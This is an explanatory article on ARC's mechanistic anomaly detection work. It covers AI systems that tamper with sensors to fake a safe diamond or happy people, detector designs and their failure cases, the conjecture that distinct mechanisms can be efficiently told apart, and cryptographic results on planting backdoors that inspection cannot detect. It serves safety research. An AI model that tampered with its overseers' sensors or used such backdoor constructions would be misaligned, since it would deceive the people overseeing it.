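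With $\varepsilon$ at 0.0012, the detector would flag only the tampering, but at 0.0009 no cause would be rare enough to leave out of the explanation, so it would flag nothing. The owner doesn't know the true rate of tampering, so the safe choice is to set $\varepsilon$ too high and accept more false alarms.

When the causes are separate, as they are here, the detector provably misses no anomalies if the bad causes have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$. The set of all good causes is then plausibly good, and it accounts for no part of a case that rests on a bad cause, so every such case scores 0. A case whose cause is missing from $\pi$ also scores 0. There is no similar guarantee against false alarms, because the detector flags every harmless cause that is no more common than $\varepsilon$. In ARC's example of a billion equally common regularities, each one is rare enough to leave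 out, so the detector flags them all.

To fix that, ARC suggests either making $\varepsilon$ smaller, which requires cleaner data, or having the AI propose a range of plans across which the diamond stays safe through roughly the usual mix of causes. A plausibly good sub-explanation can leave out one of the billion causes but not most of them, so it would still account for nearly all of the plans.

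The proof depends on causes that add up separately, and ARC says real explanations won't divide so neatly. In 2022 ARC was "quite optimistic" about extending the idea to more general heuristic arguments, but it had not shown that this would work. The algorithm also takes the explanation $\pi$ as given, which leaves open whether a short enough one exists and how to find it.

### What may a sub-explanation leave out?

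The result depends on what counts as a piece of $\pi$. Suppose a new case has the most common cause, that nobody came near the vault, and falls on a Tuesday when the outside temperature is exactly 11.3 degrees. Suppose also that a sub-explanation can keep this cause "except on Tuesdays at 11.3 degrees". The exception is far rarer than $\varepsilon$, so the sub-explanation is still plausibly good, but it doesn't cover the new case, which makes the score 0. Since every case has some rare combination of features, the detector would flag everything.

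ARC therefore wants choosing a sub-explanation to be like picking terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can sort individual cases into good and bad arbitrarily. Ordinary proofs don't meet this requirement, because a proof that something usually happens can always be split into one part for Tuesdays and another for all other days, even if the day of the week is irrelevant.

One could require the simplest explanation, which would exclude pointless exceptions. Christiano thought this might work, but ARC was looking for a kind of argument whose structure doesn't allow such exceptions. Covariance propagation looks promising because its pieces are covariances between pairs of quantities in the computation, and one can drop a covariance for every input but not for a single one. It is less clear that this would be enough for a large network, because the network may itself compute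 thousands of fine distinctions, and a sub-explanation could use each of them to single out a case.

### When the right action is a new one

New plans, like the clever defence, are a harder problem than rare causes. In his interview with Mark Xu, Filan imagined an AI that has always protected the diamond by building walls. Then the devil appears and says the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess. Xu agreed that winning at chess is probably a different mechanism from building a wall.

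David Matolcsi gives a more dramatic case in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*. A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to take the diamond, and the AI builds its own swarm to shoot them down, so the diamond falls back into place. No nanobots appeared in the trusted data. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can define "the usual reason" so that it includes this case but excludes tampering. He reports that the rest of ARC also expected false alarms in cases like this one, but thought only something fairly outlandish would cause them, while he expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. He isn't sure this is a real disagreement, since nobody has an actual algorithm to argue about.

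ARC's partial answer is that an AI confined to familiar mechanisms by a detector could still outperform people, and might even use methods that no human understands, as long as the diamond produces the camera image in the usual way. But ARC accepts that this doesn't solve ELK, which requires a method that still works in new situations.

Xu's own answer was to check only the last part of the chain, from the diamond to the image. The owner wants the diamond to be in the vault, whatever the reason, but wants it to appear on camera because it is there. A detector should therefore ignore how the AI kept the diamond safe. But it is difficult to tell a program where the last part of the chain begins. ARC thinks this is impossible with a single sensor, because nothing distinguishes the diamond's presence from the other events that lead to the image.

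### Finding the diamond with two sensors

ARC's two-sensor idea is meant to give a detector a way to locate the diamond. Xu used a camera and a scale as the sensors. Suppose that each indicates a diamond half the time in training. If their readings were independent, both would indicate one 25% of the time. Instead, both do so 50% of the time, because the diamond's presence drives both readings. Their causal histories meet at the diamond, so a detector might locate it by looking for whatever explains their agreement.

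The algorithm needs two changes. First, the effect to explain on $D$ becomes both sensors indicating a diamond together, and a sub-explanation must still account for $1-\varepsilon$ of this effect. Second, the sub-explanation must also account for each sensor's reading separately on the new input $x^*$. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that accounts for the least of the joint reading on $x^*$.

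In the case of the clever defence, a sub-explanation that accounts for either reading has to include the link from the defence to the diamond being safe. To account for the agreement on $D$, it also has to include the link from a safe diamond to both sensors reading normally together. These two links already cover the joint reading, so the score is high and the detector lets the plan through. A glider from a gun would also pass, because it travels from A to B like any other glider.

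Now suppose a robber has falsified both sensors. A sub-explanation has to include the falsified camera and scale, since it must account for each reading. But it can leave out the link between tampering and both sensors being wrong at once, because that almost never happened on $D$ and contributed almost nothing to the agreement there. The joint reading then has no explanation, and the detector flags the plan.

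Xu granted that this idea sounds absurd at first, since anyone who accepts that the camera shows a diamond and that the scale shows one must accept that both do. The idea makes sense only for a kind of argument that needn't draw every logical consequence of its parts, much as covariance propagation can track two quantities without tracking how they vary together. It is also unclear what a correlation between two sensors means on a single input, so Xu referred to the joint reading instead.

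Two sensors may also fail to single out the diamond. A fake with the right look and weight would be a common cause of both readings too, and whether the detector caught it would depend on how the model represents the difference between the fake and a real diamond. ARC uses two sensors only as the simplest case, and notes that the real world offers a far richer set of relationships for picking out one object. It thought the method looked plausible for simple explanations, such as those from cumulant propagation.

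### Deleting half of a plan

Matolcsi describes a later proposal from ARC that also relies on agreement between sensors. Half-finished tampering tends to leave the sensors in conflict. Deleting half the actions from an honest plan to defend the diamond may let the robber steal it, but every camera then shows an empty vault. If the plan is instead to tamper with two cameras, deleting half its actions may leave one showing a diamond while the other doesn't. A detector could therefore have the predictor forecast the results of many partial plans, and flag the full plan if the sensors disagree in any forecast.

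Matolcsi calls this a clever idea and thinks something like it might be useful in some cases, but he has several doubts. The number of partial plans doubles with every action, though he expects an efficient search could handle that. A harder case is an AI that hires people to do the tampering. Carrying out only half of the hiring plan would probably lead to either complete tampering or none, so no forecast would look inconsistent.

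As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hopes to delete parts of the explanation of why the plan works, such as the part about the hired people reaching the second camera. He never managed to understand how this would work. An honest defence also works partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that part of the explanation would make the predicted picture incoherent.

The robber may also tamper with the cameras. Suppose the AI protects the diamond and stops the robber from falsifying two cameras. Half of the AI's actions might protect only one camera, which would produce an inconsistent picture, so the detector would flag an honest plan. Matolcsi says ARC acknowledged this weakness and had no solution for it.

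He also doubts that the proposal has much to do with heuristic arguments. Researchers can already delete parts of a model's input or add noise to its internal activations and watch for inconsistencies. He considers such experiments very promising, but they don't need a formal theory of explanation. He suspects that ARC added the proposal to its plan after seeing that the original plan couldn't handle new situations.

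### The present state of the formal problem

Safe distillation is an easier version of MAD in which "anomaly" has an exact meaning. According to Matolcsi, ARC often works with this setting. It assumes a slow, trusted model $T$ and a faster model $U$ that has learned to give the same answers but might be a schemer. An anomaly is any input on which $U$ behaves differently from $T$. The detector has to find these inputs in about the time $U$ takes to run, so it can't run $T$ and compare.

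The definition removes the argument about nanobots and new drills, but it doesn't supply a method. Matolcsi's example is a $U$ that plays chess very well and a $T$ that searches every possible continuation, which takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move. To explain why, a detector would have to match activity in $U$'s network with steps in an enormous search, and Matolcsi can't imagine what such a match would look like. He concludes that having $T$ doesn't make the problem much easier.

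ARC has made more progress on estimating averages. Its 2026 overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, describes a form of cumulant propagation for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. The method estimates a network's average output on random inputs by calculating each layer's statistics from those of the layer before. On average over random choices of the weights, it needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. This is an advance on the small circuits of 2022, but it concerns the average output of untrained networks, whereas MAD has to attribute a single output of a trained network to one mechanism or another.

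Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) still has no well-defined conjecture behind it, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has mostly set it aside for now. An ARC researcher adds in the center's overview that nobody has given serious evidence for it either. The researcher can't begin to say how MAD would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can explain it, though many colleagues are still optimistic that it is possible.

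## Can two different mechanisms always be told apart efficiently?

Even with the right explanation, a detector may have no quick way to check whether it covers a new case. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hoped that this would never happen. *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* sets out ARC's "plan A", the conjecture that whenever two sufficiently distinct mechanisms can produce the same output, some efficient program, called a discriminator, can determine which one produced it.

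This isn't yet a mathematical statement, because nobody has defined "sufficiently distinct". When readers asked what would refute it, Paul Christiano gave a rough recipe. Take a function $f$ that outputs 0 or 1, and a property $\varphi$ that an input may or may not have. Together they form a counterexample if:

1. A heuristic argument shows that $f(x) = 1$ for at least a tenth of random inputs.
2. The argument works by showing that a tenth of inputs have $\varphi$, and that every input with $\varphi$ gives $f(x) = 1$.
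3. No similarly simple argument reaches the same result without $\varphi$.
4. No efficient program can tell whether an input has $\varphi$.

In the vault example, $\varphi$ would be "the diamond is safe", and $f(x) = 1$ would mean that the cameras show a diamond. Christiano knew of no function that meets all four conditions. Even if no such function exists, MAD can work in the worst case only if tampering always counts as a distinct mechanism, which ARC hasn't shown either.

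### Cases with an easy discriminator

The simplest example is a program that outputs 1 if either of two smaller programs, A and B, outputs 1. Running both A and B shows which was responsible.

Another of Christiano's examples uses the Game of Life. A program fills a square of 1,000 by 1,000 cells in the middle of a much larger grid, runs the rules for a million steps, and outputs 1 if any cell on the right edge comes alive. When the output is 1, the cause is usually a glider reaching that edge. Much more rarely, it is something else, such as a larger moving pattern called a spaceship. Anyone who looks at the grid can tell the two cases apart.

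A third example uses determinants. The determinant of a square grid of numbers is a sum of products, some of them with a minus sign, where each product takes one entry from every row and every column. For a grid of two rows it is $ad - bc$. It can be zero for two reasons:

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\0&6\end{pmatrix} = 0 - 0 = 0, \qquad \det\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&6\end{pmatrix} = 12 - 12 = 0.$$

Every product in the left grid contains a zero, while two nonzero products in the right grid happen to cancel. A large grid has far too many products to inspect, but we can tell the two cases apart by keeping the zeros where they are, replacing all the other entries with new random numbers, and calculating the determinant again. It will still be zero for the left grid, but almost certainly not for the right one.

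### Why 561 passes for a prime

Christiano's hardest case comes from tests for prime numbers. To test $n$, the Fermat test picks a random number $a$ below $n$ and checks whether

$$a^n \equiv a \pmod n,$$

which means that $a^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder when divided by $n$. Repeated squaring makes this fast even if $n$ has hundreds of digits. A prime passes for every $a$. Most composite numbers soon fail, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every $a$ as well. The smallest is $561 = 3 \cdot 11 \cdot 17$.

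It passes because $a^{p-1} \equiv 1 \pmod p$ for any prime $p$ that doesn't divide $a$ (Fermat's little theorem). The prime factors of 561 are 3, 11 and 17, so if none of them divides $a$, then $a^2 \equiv 1 \pmod 3$, $a^{10} \equiv 1 \pmod{11}$ and $a^{16} \equiv 1 \pmod{17}$. Since 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560, $a^{560} \equiv 1$ modulo each prime, and multiplying by $a$ gives $a^{561} \equiv a$. If one of the primes does divide $a$, this last congruence still holds for that prime because both sides are 0. So 3, 11 and 17 all divide $a^{561} - a$, and therefore their product, 561, does too.

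A number $n$ with no repeated prime factor passes the Fermat test for every $a$ exactly when $p - 1$ divides $n - 1$ for each prime factor $p$. If $n$ is prime, its only prime factor is $n$, so the condition holds trivially. For 561, the condition holds by coincidence for each of its three prime factors. Christiano treats these as two distinct mechanisms. He knows of no way to work out how often the test passes without first working out how common primes are, so "is prime" seems essential to the explanation, as his third condition requires.

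### Two tests that catch it

Primality still isn't a counterexample, because better tests exist. The Miller–Rabin test uses the fact that if $a^{n-1} \equiv 1$, then $a^{(n-1)/2}$ is a square root of 1. For a prime $n$, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and $-1$, because if $x^2 \equiv 1$, then $n$ divides $(x-1)(x+1)$, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors. A composite number with several different prime factors has other square roots of 1, and the test checks for one.

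For 561 and $a = 2$, write $560 = 16 \cdot 35$, start with $2^{35}$ and keep squaring:

$$2^{35} \equiv 263, \quad 2^{70} \equiv 166, \quad 2^{140} \equiv 67, \quad 2^{280} \equiv 1 \pmod{561}.$$

The last step shows that 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561, since $67^2 = 4489 = 8 \cdot 561 + 1$. But 67 is neither 1 nor 560, which is $-1$ modulo 561, so 561 can't be prime. We can also use the root to find factors of 561, because 66 shares the factor 33 with it and 68 shares the factor 17. Only ten values of $a$ from 1 to 560 fail to show that 561 is composite.

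The randomized AKS test replaces the number $a$ with an expression $a + X$, where $X$ is a variable. If $n$ is prime, multiplying out the $n$-th power makes every middle term a multiple of $n$, so that

$$(a + X)^n \equiv a^n + X^n \equiv a + X^n \pmod n.$$

For 561, some middle terms remain. With $a = 1$, for example, the coefficient of $X^3$ leaves a remainder of 187. A large $n$ would produce too many terms to write out, so the test sets $X^r = 1$ for some small number $r$, which reduces the expression to $r$ terms. A composite $n$ then fails with high probability.

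### A discriminator that nobody can derive

Mathematicians found these tests by thinking about numbers. ARC would need a method that finds the discriminator automatically, given only the weaker test and an explanation of why it usually passes. Miller–Rabin and AKS resemble the Fermat test, but no obvious general procedure turns it into either of them. They are also more complicated, so training might produce the Fermat test but not a better one, just as people knew the Fermat test but had no better one until the 1970s.

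Christiano hoped for a repair that takes less information to describe than the Fermat test, such as an instruction to randomise specified parts of the calculation. The trick with determinants has this form. He thought such a repair was plausible for AKS in particular. It wouldn't settle the matter, since one test might still be easier than the other to learn by gradient descent, the usual method of training networks by many small adjustments. He also thought finding a repair would be difficult, because a general method would have to reveal something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. But he focused on primality because it looked like the most hopeless case, and said success there would make him meaningfully more optimistic.

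Joe Benton, in a comment on the post, pointed out that two claims are involved:

- **Existence.** For every model $M$, there is an efficient program $P_M$ that takes an input and reports which mechanism $M$ used on it.
- **Construction.** There is an efficient algorithm that takes any model $M$ and produces $P_M$.

Being able to construct $P_M$ is a stronger condition than $P_M$ existing. For the Fermat test, $P_M$ exists and anyone can look it up, but nobody knows an algorithm that would have produced it. MAD needs construction because a developer with a newly trained network can't wait for mathematicians to study it.

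Christiano broadly agreed, but thought construction was too much to ask in its literal form. Someone might have scrambled a model's code so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can recover its structure. He argued that training able to find the scrambled model could find the key to it just as easily, so the algorithm should get some help. It would receive the model, an explanation $\pi$ of its behaviour, and a piece of advice $s$, meaning extra information about the model's structure:

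$$(M, \pi, s) \longmapsto P_M.$$

The advice must be no harder to learn than the model, though he noted that this wording isn't exact. He worked on existence first because his doubts about it were his main reason for doubting construction, and because someone should be able to find a counterexample if the existence claim is false. He still worried that construction might fail even if existence holds.

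### From primes to cameras

Christiano's analogy with sensor tampering uses cameras that show smiling people:

| Prime numbers | Sensor tampering |
|---|---|
| The Fermat test often passes for random numbers | Cameras often show smiling faces |
| "Is prime" explains why | "There are happy people here" explains why |
| Carmichael numbers also pass | Tampering also produces smiling faces |
| A search for passing numbers with some extra property returns a Carmichael number | A search for workable plans that lead to smiling faces returns tampering |

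The flaw in the Fermat test hardly matters without a search, because there are 1,229 primes below 10,000 and only seven Carmichael numbers. But if someone uses the test to search for a prime that is larger than 3 and a multiple of 3, the smallest number that passes for every $a$ is 561, which is composite, because no such prime exists. A similar problem arises when primes can have the extra property but have it much less often than composites do. In the same way, as it gets harder to keep people safe, a larger share of the plans that look good will involve tampering.

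The analogy also fits the two-sensor example that Mark Xu discussed with Filan (2023), in which a tamperer has to make both sensors wrong at once. Similarly, a Carmichael number passes a primality test because several separate facts are all true of it.

One commenter objected that this is a problem of capability, not alignment. If someone uses a physical effect that left no trace in the training data to tamper with a camera, the commenter argued, no AI could learn about it, and the remedy is better data. Christiano replied that he isn't worried about effects the AI can't predict, since nothing would lead it to choose a plan that depends on them. He worries about a model that correctly predicts the doctored footage by the same reasoning it uses for honest footage. A planner can then try plans until the footage looks good, just as someone can try numbers until one passes the Fermat test.

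Such a predictor would in some sense not know whether the people were real, and couldn't report it honestly even if it tried. Christiano finds this extremely weird. One could define ELK so that this case doesn't count as a failure, arguing that the model has no knowledge to elicit. He thinks that would be a mistake while "knowledge" is so vague, because the AI would still competently disempower people.

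### Where the 20% comes from

Christiano guesses there is about a 20% chance that the mathematical claim is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. His probability for the mathematical claim alone could therefore be higher.

One argument for the conjecture is that it would be odd for a hidden structure to affect a program's output without leaving anything an efficient test could detect. Another is that the search for counterexamples had failed. Even primality, which came closest to being a counterexample, turned out to have good tests.

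He also objected that a statement about all programs would have consequences for number theory, for physical systems that change over time and for neural networks, and that he had never seen anything quite like it. The intuition about hidden structure is also weaker than it looks, because a structure can affect the output and remain implicit. For example, the result of the Fermat test depends on whether a number has factors, but the test doesn't produce them. Similarly, a determinant can reveal that a nonzero product of entries exists without showing which entries form it. Finally, primality suggests that even where a way to tell two mechanisms apart exists, we might not be able to construct it.

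The lack of counterexamples would be stronger evidence if people knew exactly what would count as one. Christiano admitted that outsiders can't easily join the search without first spending a lot of time on what he called "vague philosophy". He also saw a risk of redefining "distinct" to exclude any example that caused trouble.

### Candidate counterexamples

Cryptography provides a concrete example of that risk. Let $N$ be the product of two large primes. For any $x$ that shares no factor with $N$, the Jacobi symbol is the product of two signs, one for each prime. The sign for a prime is plus if $x$ leaves the same remainder as some square number when divided by that prime, and minus otherwise. There is a fast way to calculate the Jacobi symbol without knowing the primes. The result is plus if both signs are plus or both are minus. With $N = 15$, for example, both 4 and 2 get a plus, but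 4 is a square, so both of its signs are plus, while both signs for 2 are minus. Cryptographers assume that for large $N$ no efficient program can distinguish the two cases without the factors, and the security of some encryption depends on this assumption.

This example doesn't meet Christiano's third condition, even though it seems to have one output with two causes and no discriminator. The Jacobi symbol is $+1$ for half of all $x$, and a short symmetry argument proves this without separating the two cases, so the cases aren't essential to the explanation. This answer is reasonable, but it depends heavily on what counts as a similarly simple argument, which nobody has made precise.

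After publishing the post, Christiano was looking for another good candidate, an automatic way to extend the Fermat test, or a clear sense in which primes and Carmichael numbers aren't really distinct mechanisms although honest and doctored footage are. The last would mean that he had chosen a misleading example. Commenters supplied none of these. One pointed to research on small image classifiers in which different ways of solving a task correspond to separate solutions that training can reach. That research helps to tell one trained network from another, but the conjecture is about two mechanisms inside the same network.

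The strongest evidence against the general claim has since come from cryptographic work on planted backdoors and obfuscated programs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), accepts that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, ordinary analysis of the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore now plans to collect advice while the model is training. With this plan, ARC gives up the literal construction claim but keeps Christiano's weaker one.

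### What else would fail with it

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* separates two claims that ARC's plan needs. Tractability of explanation means one can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from tampering. Tractability of discrimination means one can efficiently find a program that tells the two apart, whether or not the program explains anything. In 2022 ARC had no strong argument for either claim in the worst case, and no convincing counterexample.

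Being able to tell two mechanisms apart is the more basic requirement. In a deliberately oversimplified example, a single neuron represents whether a person is standing in front of the camera. Finding that neuron would be the hard part of explaining why the model predicts faces, and the neuron would also distinguish real people from doctored footage. If nothing in the network plays this role, even in a much more complicated form, ARC's explanations have no such feature to identify.

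If no efficient discriminator exists, the problem extends well beyond MAD. ELK research usually looks for a training objective that rewards honest answers, but even perfect labels for arbitrarily complex situations couldn't produce an honest reporter, because training can't find a program that doesn't exist. Interpretability researchers might likewise understand the network in some sense and still be unable to tell whether it favours a plan because the plan works or because the plan fools the cameras.

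Debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and amplification, in which people answer hard questions with the help of AI assistants, would face the same problem. Both rely on finding descriptions of the world that people can understand with help, but the best predictions might come from an opaque model. These methods might fail less badly, by producing systems that are honest but uncompetitive. Christiano warns that this could still be catastrophic if developers don't coordinate, since others would build the opaque systems. He is more hopeful about recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help people judge the work of other AI systems. It could work if people and their assistants can protect the sensors from attackers that plan with an opaque predictor. He finds this very plausible, but thinks it needs extra assumptions about the real world.

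All of this follows only if discrimination fails for tampering itself. A strange function from number theory could refute the general conjecture without applying to camera tampering, and honest reporters and interpretability could then still work. Benton thought that a discriminating algorithm probably doesn't always exist, but chose to focus on the possibility that one exists for tampering, because otherwise no algorithm could separate good outcomes from fake ones. That is a sensible reason to work on the tampering case, but it isn't evidence that discrimination is possible there. Christiano said that discriminating between mechanisms is a subproblem of ARC's approach to ELK, and that someone might solve ELK without it.

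### Hardening the sensors

The Alignment Research Center describes three fallbacks in case plan A fails. The most practical is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than doing the task properly. If AI systems helped defend the sensors, the contest would be between AI systems that plan with opaque predictors and all other AI systems.

One commenter suggested putting a tag inside the diamond. The tag would hold a secret key and continually prove to the camera that it has the key, without revealing it. A thief would have to extract the key, or replace the diamond without interrupting the signal, in the time between two frames. The commenter wasn't sure that the idea would work beyond a diamond in a vault, and there is no obvious equivalent of the tag for a healthy, happy person.

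This fallback needs no theory of mechanisms, and developers could start on it now. But it would leave the world in a state Christiano finds frightening, in which the most capable AI systems all "want" to tamper and only the balance of physical power stops them. A single wrong assumption or outside shock could upset that balance.

### Tampering that takes deliberate effort

It is much easier to build sensors that nobody can corrupt by accident than to build incorruptible ones. If random actions almost never lead to tampering, the danger comes from the system that proposes the actions. One could then try to show that a system that deliberately proposes tampering must be able to distinguish it from honest work, even if the predictor can't.

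Carmichael numbers give some support to this idea. One known way to build one is to choose $k$ so that $6k+1$, $12k+1$ and $18k+1$ are all prime, and multiply the three. With $k = 1$ this gives $7 \cdot 13 \cdot 19 = 1729$. Anyone who builds a number this way knows its factors, so they know it isn't prime. Christiano likewise says that the primality example doesn't carry over easily from predictors to proposers, which suggests that predictor failures and proposer failures may be different problems.

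But the recipe is only one way to find a Carmichael number. A proposer might learn to suggest successful plans without distinguishing honest ones from tampering, just as a predictor might. Christiano regards this as the main obstacle. Another worry is that a simple action, such as building a second agent to do the tampering, might always be available. He answers that if the second agent has to tamper deliberately, there is again something to detect.

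### Checking that the model knows

The remaining fallback relies on the intuition that it would be odd for an AI to deceive its sensors without representing that it is doing so. Researchers would define "knowledge" so that a dangerous AI counts as knowing that it is disempowering people, design a detector that catches tampering when the AI knows about it, and verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to work.

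The verification might rely on the fact that a person in a room is a physical object with interacting parts, whereas a number's primality is more like a raw fact with little internal structure to inspect. If a model has a detailed mechanical picture of what it predicts, perhaps it must contain the information needed to tell different mechanisms apart, which the Fermat test lacks. Researchers could then monitor whether their models have such a picture. They could also track how hard it is for a model to answer honest questions about the world, to notice if it gets harder.

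Christiano calls this a vague catch-all. It depends on a definition of knowledge that nobody has, and he had warned against relying on the word. Its advantage over plan A is that it doesn't have to hold for every possible program. Developers would only need to establish it for the models they build, and they could check it by experiment. However, ARC adopted its worst-case standard partly to avoid depending on such checks.

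## What does complexity theory prove about detecting hidden triggers?

Nobody has stated MAD precisely enough to prove anything about it, but cryptographers and complexity theorists have proved a good deal about planted backdoors. Their results depend on when the defender checks for a backdoor. Before any input arrives, the defender has to decide whether the model contains a backdoor at all, and for some models no efficient inspection can do that. Once an input arrives, the defender only has to decide whether that input is the trigger, which can be easy or impossible depending on which functions the attacker can choose from.

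### Inspecting a model at rest

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. The model does well on every test the bank runs. But the company keeps a secret key, which lets it change a few digits of any application so that the model approves it. Such a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one.

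If the bank can only feed in applications and read the decisions, the company can backdoor any model. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. These functions make it possible to build digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a check to the model that treats part of each application as a signature of the rest, and the backdoor takes over if the signature is valid. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original. However, anyone who reads the model's code can see the check.

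Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result, which holds even when the bank sees all the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a one-hidden-layer network but leaves the first layer's weights at their random starting values. The company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and cheats only in generating the random numbers, which look like ordinary noise but have a hidden regularity along one secret direction. Detecting that regularity would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. If they are right, no efficient test can certify that such a network is robust to small changes in its input, because the test could not distinguish a robust network from one in which every input has a trigger nearby.

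The company activates this backdoor by adding the same key to every input, so anyone who learns the key from one triggered input can reuse it. It is also an open question whether the backdoor can be made to survive training all of a network's weights, as developers normally do.

The company might instead try to hide the signature check by scrambling the code with indistinguishability obfuscation (iO). An iO program takes a circuit, a computation built from simple logic gates, and returns another circuit that computes the same function. If two circuits of equal size compute the same function, no efficient program can tell their obfuscated versions apart. Cryptographers have constructed iO from well-studied assumptions that certain problems are hard. iO alone doesn't hide a backdoor, because its guarantee covers only circuits that compute the same function, and a clean model and a backdoored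 one compute different functions.

Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, got around this for cases where developers also obfuscate their honest models, perhaps to protect trade secrets or private training data. Such a developer trains a network by any method, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit and converts it back to a network. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, an attacker can give the resulting network a backdoor that nobody can efficiently detect, even with all the weights.

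A backdoor that opens only for a password shows roughly why this is possible. The circuit stores a long string and checks whether a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches short random strings into longer ones that look random, turns the password into that string. If the stored string were truly random, almost certainly no password would work. The circuit would then compute the same function as the clean one, and iO would hide the difference. But no efficient program can distinguish a truly random string from a generated one, so none can detect whether a password exists.

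The theorem doesn't cover networks that developers release without obfuscating them, and Kalavasis and colleagues think an equally strong result is unlikely to hold for every training procedure. *Backdoors in ML*, Alam and Saalmann's April 2026 notes on an MIT lecture, still described backdoors that full inspection can't detect as possible for "a limited class of models".

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) has since expanded that class by showing how to plant backdoors in a large class of deep feedforward networks. The backdoored networks are statistically close to honestly trained ones, so an inspector couldn't reliably tell them apart even with unlimited computing time. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient program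 can find such inputs without the backdoor.

These theorems rule out a general method for certifying that a finished model has no backdoor. They limit a defender who already has a triggered input less. With the signature backdoor, for example, someone who can read the code can detect the trigger by running the model on that input and seeing whether the signature check succeeds.

### The rules of the game

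In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Paul Christiano, Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte and Mark Xu study this second kind of defender. Their functions take $n$ bits and output 0 or 1, and all come from a class $\mathcal{F}$ that both players know. The attacker also knows the defender's method. As described earlier, the attacker first picks a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$. Chance then draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker, who now knows the trigger, picks a backdoored function $f^*$. The choice is valid only if $f^*(x^*) \neq f(x^*)$ and

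$$\Pr_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f^*(x) \neq f(x)] \le \varepsilon.$$

The defender receives either $f$ with a fresh random input or $f^*$ with $x^*$, depending on a coin toss. The defender reads the function's full description, can run it on more random inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, and then accepts or rejects.

The defender wins if it accepts the original function, if it rejects the backdoored one, or if the attacker's choice wasn't valid. A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every attacker.

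An attacker who could choose the trigger would make the two functions interchangeable. Even a random trigger isn't enough if the attacker sees it before picking $f$. For example, take the functions that output 1 on exactly one input, and let all inputs be equally likely. An attacker who saw $x^*$ first could let $f$ output 1 at $x^*$, then remove that backdoor by letting $f^*$ output 1 at some other random point instead. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a function that outputs 1 at a single point, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess.

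Under the actual rules, the attacker commits to $f$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn, so the special point of $f$ is almost never $x^*$. This means $f$ almost always outputs 0 at $x^*$, and $f^*$ must output 1 there. The defender can therefore win nearly every game by rejecting whenever the function outputs 1. A random trigger makes defence possible because the attacker has to change $f$ at a point they couldn't prepare for, and that change may be detectable.

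### A defender with unlimited time

Whether a hidden trigger leaves a detectable trace depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For example, functions on the number line that output 1 above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single point either label but can't label the lower of two points 1 and the higher one 0. Functions that output 1 inside an interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2, because they can label any two points freely but can't label three points 1, 0, 1. The Alignment Research Center notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters.

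Let $d$ be the VC dimension of $\mathcal{F}$. If the defender has unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ stands for a constant factor that the proof pins down only within a range. This theorem needs no cryptographic assumption. With $d = 1{,}000$ and functions that differ on at most one input in a million, the best defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of games. If the functions may differ on one input in a thousand, no defender does noticeably better than guessing.

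The attacker's half of the proof uses a set of $d$ inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker picks a random labelling of this set as $f$, then flips the label of $x^*$ to get $f^*$. Because the labels are independent, the flipped label looks no different from the others.

The defender's half uses learning. The defender runs the suspect function on a batch of random inputs, uses the results to predict what a function in $\mathcal{F}$ should output on the given input, and compares the prediction with the suspect function's actual output. The batch must be small enough that it probably misses every input on which $f$ and $f^*$ differ. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, a batch of about 200,000 has at most a 20% chance of hitting one. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and takes a majority vote, so the batches that do hit one are unlikely to change the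 result. If $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/d$, any valid $f^*$ must be a strange function, and the vote recovers a more normal one.

### Learning is enough, but not always necessary

The prediction method in that proof takes exponential time, so an efficient defence needs an efficient way to learn. The standard definition of learning here is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. A class of functions is efficiently PAC learnable if some polynomial-time program can take random labelled examples of any function in the class, under any distribution of inputs, and produce a rule that is wrong on at most a chosen fraction of inputs. The program may fail to produce such a rule with at most a chosen probability.

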